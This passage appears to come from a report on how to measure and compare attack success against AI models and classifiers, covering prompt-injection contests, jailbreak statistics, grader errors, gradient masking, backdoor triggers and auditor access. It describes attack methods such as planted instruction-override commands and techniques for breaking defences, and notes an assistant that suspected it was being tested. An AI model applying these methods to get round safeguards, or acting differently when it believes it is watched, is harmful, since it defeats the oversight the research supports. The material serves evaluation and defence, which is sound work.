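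The researchers also tested every model against 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models is therefore a particularly easy test for a strong one.

### Changes between model generations

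In the replay, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this drop is because the list included attacks that people had written for the older model and none written for the newer one. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But replayed attacks are a static test, and Gemini 4 Argon still failed in 34 of the 100 scenarios when the attackers could adapt.

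Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that participants in the first competition, in September 2024, broke the weakest models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. He said that models had since become substantially more robust, and that fewer people were able and willing to attack agents because it took more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. He gave no equivalent times for 2026, and Gray Swan sells testing services to the companies whose models it attacks.

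Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the newest results, from a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Across 24 models, the share of attempts in which attacks succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range was similar in the earlier follow-up contest, but the tasks, participants and models all differed, so the similarity does not mean that models have stopped improving. The gap between the best and worst models in one contest is more informative, because the models faced the same tasks and participants did not know which one they were attacking.

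Gray Swan now repeats its prompt-injection contest with new scenarios, which keeps developers from training on the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. A larger contest in October and November offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Its targets included the software that connects models to their tools in real products, so it came closer to testing the whole system than the simulated settings of 2025 did.

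### Live systems and bug bounties

Outsiders occasionally get to attack a system in real use. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to make his email assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If attacks had succeeded at the rate recorded for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 successes.

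The conditions were much harder for the attackers than in the competition. The owner had told the assistant not to reply to emails, so people got almost no feedback, and sent only about three emails each. After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise, which a real victim's assistant would have no reason to think. For a time it also read emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. The result is encouraging about casual attackers who get no feedback, but it does not show how the assistant would fare against someone who could practise on a copy.

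Companies can also pay for attacks through a bug bounty, an offer of money to outsiders who report security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. A bounty runs continuously and covers the product customers use. It also gives outsiders permission to test, but only within the company's rules.

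Those rules often exclude the attacks discussed here. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes a weakness in AI agents and includes the replies of several companies that were told about it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that its programme excludes prompt injections that ask the AI to run untrusted instructions. OpenAI said that it does not reward problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also have a verifiable effect on the security of a service the programme covers. A company could therefore run a generous bounty for years without paying for any prompt injections, even if its agents were easy to divert.

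## Measuring and comparing attack success

One working attack is enough to claim a bug bounty, but comparing two systems requires an attack success rate, and two honest testers can get very different rates for the same system. Suppose the engineers behind the upload filter try to get 200 forbidden pictures past it. They have to decide whether to count pictures that the filter would have let through unaltered, how many versions of each picture to send, and how to combine the results of different attacks. They also need someone to check that the altered pictures still show the forbidden content. People who test language models face similar choices. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the measured rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as on the model.

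### Which cases count

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were unusually careful about which cases to count. They tested Jev, a model that answers questions with a yes-or-no probability, a chosen option or a rating instead of text. Web services use such models for tasks like moderating posts, and often act on the answers automatically. The researchers altered 862 questions with twelve black-box methods, such as adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer, and counted how often Jev's decision became wrong.

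The attacks targeted only questions that Jev had answered correctly, since otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes would count as successes. A review, carried out mostly by language models, checked whether each alteration left the correct answer unchanged, and 5,586 of 7,802 altered questions passed. The review cut the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3% for a method that adds wrong options very close to the correct one, mostly because many of the added options restated the correct answer. Altered questions that had fooled a model got a stricter check than the others, so the review may also have removed some valid successes.

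Jailbreak tests can go wrong in a similar way if the requests aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that an earlier study had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any attack. Some asked for ordinary information, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven of the others borderline and two harmless. The earlier study reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is weak evidence of a safety problem if the models could properly have answered some of the requests.

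### Combining several attacks

Suppose the engineers try three attacks on each of five forbidden pictures.

| Picture | Cropping | Transfer attack | Query-based attack | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| 2 | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| 3 | Blocked | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| 4 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
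| Share blocked | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The filter blocks 67% of the pictures on average across the three attacks, and 60% against the strongest single attack. But an uploader can try all three attacks on the same picture, and then the filter blocks only picture 5.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this last figure, the worst case for each example. Write $r(a,x)$ for the filter's result on picture $x$ after attack $a$, with 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. The recommended measure is on the left:

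$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ r(a,x)\;\le\;\min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ r(a,x)$$

The right-hand side is the filter's accuracy against the strongest single attack. This is never lower than the worst-case accuracy, and in the table it is 40 points higher. Carlini and colleagues say that the two sides are often very close in practice. The recommended measure also makes it possible to compare two defences when each does better against a different attack.

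Against Jev, the strongest method, a planted command to ignore the question's instructions, changed 92.0% of the correct decisions on which the researchers could fairly test it. At least one of the twelve methods succeeded on 91.5% of all the questions Jev had answered correctly. The overall success rate in Hu and colleagues' abstract is only 46.3% because it pools every combination of question and method, including many from weak methods such as reordering the options.

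Pooling results from different attacks can hide a weakness if most of the attempts use weak attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with four families of automated jailbreaks. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the most effective family succeeded in 8.5% of attempts. A family of fixed disguises, such as encodings, succeeded in only 0.17% but made up 46,956 of the 66,954 attempts. Pooling all the attempts would give a success rate of 2.0%. Franco avoids this problem by reporting each family separately.

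### Repeated attempts

In jailbreak research, the "attack success rate" is usually the share of harmful requests on which an attack eventually succeeds, not the share of attempts that succeed. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. This calculation assumes that every case is equally vulnerable. If the attack always works on the same 2% of cases and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. The table also includes a scenario between these two.

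| Attempts per case | Every case has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, the rest none | 2% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 2% |

One attempt per case cannot distinguish these systems, although the first is far more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. Testers have to repeat the attack on the same cases to find out which kind they have. For a given average chance of success per attempt, the formula gives the highest possible success rate when attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may exceed that rate.

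Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with 100 harmful requests and two versions of Llama 2. They varied how randomly the models chose their words and collected 49 answers to each request at each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily with randomness. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on others, and a small chance per answer becomes a larger chance of at least one success over 49 answers.

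### Attempts in system cards

Some AI companies now report success by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents they publish on a new model's testing. Anthropic did so in February 2026 for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent that operated a graphical interface with no added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

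If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. It was still below 80% after 200, so probably either some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, or later attempts repeated much of what had already failed. A reader could not have calculated the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, reports tests in four kinds of environment with an attacker that adapts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6, and in 0.5% with safeguards. The 31.5% and the 17.8% from February come from different environments, so the difference doesn't show that Opus became easier to hijack. The 0.5% should also be reported with the number of attempts. Over 200 independent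 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, but it would hardly grow with more attempts if the successes all came from a few weak scenarios.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives a single score of 0.963 for resistance to known prompt injections, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, with no breakdown by attempts. If the score is one minus the success rate, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, a large relative increase that is easy to miss when both scores are close to 1. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the results that OpenAI later added to its card for GPT-5.6. Few attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded, but more succeeded through tools and outside content. An average over both routes would depend on how many test cases OpenAI chose for each.

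Summaries of results are often less informative than the tests behind them. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test reported. This helps a customer choose between the two models but does not show how many attempts an attacker would need.

### Fair baselines and enough time

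Researchers usually show that a new attack is good by comparing it with older ones. The comparison is unfair if the new attack gets more information, attempts or time. Suya and colleagues found an example of unequal information in work on image classifiers. A published method called ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than Square Attack, the random search described earlier, but it chose its queries using four substitute models, while Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes in the simplest way they could, by trying a transfer attack first and running Square Attack only on the pictures for which the transfer failed.

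| Attack | Substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as the method presented as the best. Its average of 117 queries probably combines many pictures that needed only one with a few that needed thousands, so the median would be useful too.

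Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one attack got far more attempts than the other. The first, a jailbreak that varies a model's sampling settings, collected 392 answers to each request and kept the most harmful. The second, the gradient-based suffix search of Zou and colleagues, collected only one. The first had a reported success rate of 89% on a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for the second. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

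This suggests using repeated sending of the unaltered request as a baseline, since it takes almost no effort. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from the earlier study 50 times, using a high-randomness setting. Llama 2 7B gave at least one answer graded harmful for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak that cannot clearly beat plain repetition adds little to what an attacker can already do.

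Published baselines can also be out of date. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence with a reported accuracy of 99% under attack, which someone later reduced to 80%. Anyone comparing a new defence with it should use the 80% figure.

Researchers often compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of optimisation steps, typically 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues object that real attackers have no reason to stop there, since they run the steps on their own computers. One targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, succeeded less than 20% of the time after 40 steps but nearly 80% when it ran for longer, and even the longer run took less time than 40 steps of a rival attack. With the same number of steps, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it ran almost twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of images.

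Carlini and colleagues suggest checking whether an attack has had enough time by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. They note that hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. This reasoning applies to work on the attacker's own computer, but a site may well limit an uploader to 100 queries, in which case the attack should be tested with 100.

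An uploader who prepares a transfer attack has to decide when to stop modifying the picture, and neither success nor loss on the substitute is a reliable guide. In the experiments of Suya and colleagues, attacks fooled the substitutes almost every time within the first few steps, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. Against one target trained on adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the substitute continued to increase. A tester who watches the target's results and reports the best point is therefore using information that an uploader with a single try would not have.

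If a test is too easy, good and bad attacks get the same score. With a large perturbation budget, almost every attack that Suya and colleagues tried succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ordinary models. When they halved the budget to 8/255, success rates fell below 60%, and the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points against a target trained on adversarial examples. Kaur similarly argues that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models cannot help anyone tell them apart.

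### Errors by graders

Most large jailbreak tests rely on a language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues show how two equally safe models can get different measured attack success rates. In their example, attacks succeed on both models exactly half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, the grader recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The rates differ even though the grader is the same and equally accurate on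 both models. The paper also cites a real case in which two graders often marked safe answers from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 1%, a grader that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report a rate of almost 6%, and most of the successes it reports will be false positives.

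A search that optimizes for a grader's score may find text that fools the grader instead of the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that graders are themselves machine-learning models and so vulnerable to adversarial examples. The researchers therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

Franco graded attacks automatically in two stages. A scorer flagged possible successes during the attack, and then five models from different companies judged the flagged answers. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five classified the answer as harmful. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged answers, so the scorer alone would have reported more than six times as many successes. The share of all flagged answers classified as harmful also varied by judge, from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

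The table shows how the measured success rate depends on the number of judges who must agree. It covers two families of attack: a tree search that adapts to the model's replies and a single persuasive rewording.

| Judges required | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
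| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate in every row. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two judges are enough to count an attack as successful, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more must agree. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 looks less safe therefore depends on how many judges the tester required to agree.

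The panel also could not recover any successes that the first scorer missed, because it saw only the answers that scorer had flagged. Franco read a small sample of answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied what the attacker had asked for, so a person who checked only the first lines would have wrongly overruled the panel.

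### Random variation

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a wrong answer after an attack is not always due to the attack. Hu and colleagues measured this by repeatedly sending Jev unaltered questions, and four of the 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. They also sent each altered question three times and counted an attack as successful only if at least two answers were wrong. If random errors were independent, at least two of the three answers would be wrong by chance on fewer than one in 100,000 questions. Random errors may cluster on a few difficult questions, but they are far too rare to explain a success rate of 46.3%. They could matter much more in a test where attacks succeed only 0.5% of the time.

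The choice of test cases is another source of error. Zhang and colleagues' search that has the model compare inputs succeeded on 20 of 50 harmful requests (40%) to Claude Sonnet 4. With so few requests, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. More attempts on the same 50 requests would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty is about how the attack would do on other requests.

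Similar test cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The 862 questions for Jev came from only 71 scenarios, and an attack that works on one question about a bank card may well work on another. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios instead of single questions.

### Comparing one model with another

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which rules out comparing the success rate after one attempt with the rate after 392. They draw an analogy to a medical trial, where nobody would compare a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old one's three-year rate. Second, the test must measure those quantities accurately, with suitable requests and a reliable grader.

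Franco's comparison of Claude models meets much of this standard. Every model in the table was tested with the same 7,826 harmful requests, the same two families of attack and the same five judges. But the attacker changed between rounds. A modified version of the open model Qwen3 32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later a version of the newer Qwen3.8 27B attacked Fable 5.1. The success rate was 8.19% on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% on Fable 5. This difference could mean that the newer Claude model is easier to jailbreak or that the newer attacker is more effective.

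The first-stage scorer for the tree search also changed, from a separate model to the attacking model itself. This could have affected the count in two ways, because the scorer both guides the search and selects which answers the panel sees.

Franco gives two reasons to think that the attacker does not explain the whole difference. First, a stronger attacker should raise success rates by similar amounts across attack families, but the rate for persuasive rewordings rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the rate for tree search rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. This is not conclusive, because a newer attacker model might have improved at persuasion in particular. Second, the success rate of tree search on requests related to child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not cause. This drop shows that Fable 5.1 probably improved in that area, but not that it got worse in others.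 Franco concludes that the direction of the overall change is easier to defend than its size, and that running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would settle the question. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 does not have this problem, because both faced the same attacker.

Blank replies complicate that comparison. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 in 56.1%, and an empty reply cannot count as harmful. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from declining to answer more often. For a company worried about harmful output, the rate over all attempts is the relevant one, because a blank reply to a harmful request is still a successful defence. The rate among answered attempts helps explain why the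 models differ, but the comparison is imperfect because the two models answered different sets of requests.

### What to ask for in a report

A reader who wants to rely on a published success rate should ask for:

- the threat model, the version of the target, the date of the test and which safeguards were active
- the rule for including cases, and the results on the same cases without an attack
- the share of cases on which any of the attacks succeeded, as well as the rate for each attack
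- success after several different numbers of attempts on the same cases, and whether the attacker could learn from each failure
- baselines with the same information, attempts and running time, including plain repetition of the unaltered input
- the attack's settings and stopping rule, and whether the tester chose them before seeing the target's results
- the grader's error rates for each target and each type of attack, based on people reading complete answers
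- a margin of error that allows for similar test cases, and the error rate on repeated unaltered inputs
- for comparisons between models, the same attacker, scorer and grader throughout, or a separate test of anything that changed
- the result of every individual attempt, because readers can rarely correct a flawed comparison from the published averages alone

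## What a failed black-box attack shows

Suppose a tester attacks the upload filter through the public site for a month and gets nothing past it. The filter may be robust, or the tester may have run out of accounts, misjudged the resizing or chosen an attack that suits some other filter. A success would have been easier to interpret, because one altered picture on the site would have proved that the filter can fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one way past a defence, and a defender, who has to show that there is none.

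### From white-box to black-box robustness

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, because someone who knows the weights can ignore them and just send queries. Write $E$ for all the altered versions of a picture that stay within the budget and fool the filter, $W$ for those that the best white-box attacker would find, and $B$ for those that the best black-box attacker would find. Then

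$$B \subseteq W \subseteq E$$

If $W$ is empty, $B$ is empty too, so robustness to every white-box attacker implies robustness to every black-box attacker. The reverse does not hold. $B$ may be empty only because the site closes accounts after a few flagged queries, while $W$ contains thousands of pictures that someone who later gets a leaked copy of the model could find.

The implication holds only if both attackers face the same limits on the input. A filter that withstands every pixel change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a cropped picture, whichever attacker crops it. The implication also assumes true robustness, which a test can only estimate. In practice, a white-box test finds some part of $W$, and a poor one may find nothing even when a black-box attacker could succeed.

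### How a step function hides a weakness

Gradient masking is a common reason for white-box tests to fail in this way. Suppose the filter rounds every colour value down to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. Every value from 0.60 up to but not including 0.70 becomes 0.6. Small changes within that range have no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But raising a value from 0.69 to 0.71 changes the rounded value to 0.7, and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, allows this. Enough such jumps may fool the filter, and a black-box attacker can find them without a gradient by trying values such as 0.71.

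A published defence called thermometer encoding had this flaw. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples. The table shows the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under three attacks with a budget of 0.031.

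| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' own attack | White-box | 80% |
| Transfer from another adversarially trained model | Black-box | 67% |
| Corrected attack by Athalye and colleagues | White-box | 30% |

The second row shows that the attack in the first was flawed, because an attacker with less access should not do better. Athalye and colleagues corrected the attack by keeping the step function when computing the model's output but replacing it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still useful. Under their attack, the defended model was less accurate than a model with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding, which kept 47% accuracy.

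The transfer attack exposed the faulty test but caused fewer than half as many errors as the corrected attack. A black-box attack can therefore show that a white-box result overstates a model's robustness, without showing by how much.

The same study examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The masking came from a step function or similar operation in some defences, and from randomness or a long chain of computations in which the gradient vanished or exploded in others. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

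### Checking a white-box test

Black-box attacks can therefore also be used to check white-box tests. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend that designers who claim white-box robustness also try a transfer attack, an attack that estimates gradients from scores, and one that needs only labels. The label-only attack matters because a defence can also distort the scores, for instance by rounding them.

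Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide a problem. Suppose a gradient-based attack fools the filter on 60 of 100 images, and a gradient-free attack fools it on 50, including 20 on which the gradient-based attack failed. The gradient-based attack has the higher success rate, as expected, but the filter is vulnerable on at least 80 images, and the white-box test missed a quarter of them. Square Attack exposed a much larger error of this kind on the digit classifier with misleading gradients.

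If the gradient-free attack does worse, however, the white-box test may still have missed something, since both attacks may have failed. According to the guidelines, randomised models were the most common cause of failure for gradient-free attacks in 2019. These attacks compare the model's outputs on nearly identical inputs, and a randomised model's outputs may differ by chance alone.

One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers' strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on a much larger set of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, using the fact that

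$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random resizing and padding. A sample of choices at each step was enough to estimate the right-hand side, and accuracy fell to zero. For such defences the guidelines suggest first fixing the randomness at a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and see how much protection it adds.

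Testers can also check a failed black-box attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the picture, known as the perturbation budget. Without that limit, any attack should eventually succeed, if only by replacing the forbidden picture with an acceptable one. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, so a change of up to 0.5 per value can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If an attack fails even with that budget, the fault is in the attack. Testers can also run the attack on a similar model with no defence, or on one they have deliberately weakened. If the attack passes these checks and still fails on the real filter, its failure is better evidence of robustness, although a different attack might succeed.

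### Rare failures and random tests

Random testing supports a more exact conclusion than a failed attack does, but that conclusion is about how common failures are. A million random trials will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion failure. But if $m$ independent trials on random inputs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/m$. A million ordinary pictures without an error would still be compatible with a rate of almost three in a million, or nearly 3,000 errors a year on a site that handles a billion pictures annually.

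A tester who has tried 50 attacks without success cannot calculate a similar limit, because the 50 are not a random sample of the attacks people will invent, and an attacker needs only one that works. Even the $3/m$ limit holds only if the test pictures resemble those that users upload.

### A theoretical limit

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies what happens when test inputs differ from real ones in the worst possible way. Srivastava considers a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs, called triggers, and gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model on all others. Triggers make up a share $p_{\text{test}}$ of the test inputs and a larger share $p_{\text{use}}$ of the inputs in real use. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, with losses running from 0 to 1.

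The main result concerns a tester who draws $m$ random test inputs and then estimates the model's average loss in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}\,\Delta}{4}\,(1-p_{\text{test}})^m$$

The factor on the right is the chance that none of the $m$ inputs is a trigger. When that chance is high, the two models usually look identical to the tester, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. If one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, the tester needs 1,000 queries on average to find the first trigger and about 2,996 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

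An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers rather than sampling at random. Srivastava extends the result to such testers by scattering the triggers so that no strategy finds them faster than guessing. But this makes triggers equally rare in real use, on average, so the guaranteed error is at most 0.00025 at a trigger rate of 0.001. The paper then uses cryptography to make triggers common in use but still hidden from testers. Someone with a secret key can produce triggers at will, while a tester without it cannot find one in any feasible amount of time.

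Srivastava presents these as worst-case models and does not suggest that typical trained models behave this way. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that engineers rarely tested in snow, although its owner lives in a snowy region. That is a serious gap in testing, but a tester who thinks of snow can test for it. The assumptions better fit a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and triggers with a secret signal. They fit an ordinary image classifier poorly, because its scores change as the picture changes and an attacker can use them to search for weaknesses step by step.

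The paper also concludes that looking inside the model avoids the limit, but the comparison is uneven. Its white-box tester has samples of real use, which the black-box tester lacks, and a tool assumed to recognise triggers better than chance. A black-box tester with the same samples would encounter triggers as often as users do. By a standard statistical bound, averaging the loss on 185 of those samples would estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The theory therefore supports using realistic test data at least as strongly as it supports access to the weights.

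The model may also have been trained on the test data and memorised the right answers. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that a tester who sees only the model's outputs on such data can measure performance accurately only if a fairly small number of inputs account for most real use. A transit company's chatbot may come close to meeting this condition, because many passengers ask what a monthly pass costs and a memorised answer is as good as any other. Attackers look for unusual inputs, so attacks do not meet it. Talwar also shows that for some kinds of task, testers can do better by querying the model on fresh inputs, even without knowing the correct answers.

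### The case for giving testers more access

A company's testers may have weeks to find a weakness, whereas attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is in use. Extra access can partly make up for the shorter time. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each kind of access allows. With queries alone, auditors can use fixed test sets, attacks by hand, transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks. With the weights, they can also follow gradients, alter the model's internal activity and study the mechanisms behind a behaviour. They can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Documents, training data and the company's own test results help them decide where to look.

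Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. Testers have far too many possible inputs to cover, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot study the parts of the system separately, so a weak classifier could remain hidden behind a good account check until someone used an older account. A company that knows the test can also train its model to pass without fixing the underlying fault.

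Black-box tests can miss flaws that auditors with more access find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team of auditors with a language model's weights and training data discovered an objective that the organisers had hidden in the model, while a team with only ordinary query access did not. The training data also helped the first team, so the exercise does not show how much the weights alone contributed. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors, holds that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss.

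Goyal and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the value of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the target model they could see and how many queries they could make.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
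| Detect a developer who reports the answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four open models | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from queries and computing power |

When the auditors had to detect kinds of lies they had not trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power did. None of the three tasks was a search for adversarial examples, and the small classifiers were far simpler than a commercial system. Still, the results are a reason for auditors to specify what they want to find before they ask for the weights.

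*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the most capable AI systems. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access to the system | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions, with raw scores for possible next words | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
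| 2 | Grey-box access to the main systems | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Weights, training data and checks on the hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Their sample conclusion for a first-level audit is a good model for reporting a failed attack. In it, they give the length of the evaluation and the type of access, and claim only that the auditors found no evidence of one particular ability.

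### Confidentiality, security and cost

Companies object that deeper access exposes trade secrets and personal data. Charnock and colleagues favour more access but take the security risks seriously. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, as researchers showed when they extracted the last layers of OpenAI models. An evaluator could misuse a version without safety training, or carry knowledge from one client to a competing one. Supervising evaluators takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

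Another argument for limited access is that queries measure the behaviour users encounter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The method also works on any kind of model. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in an audit but weak reasons for relying on them alone, because the results are faithful only for the inputs auditors tried and the version of the system they tested.

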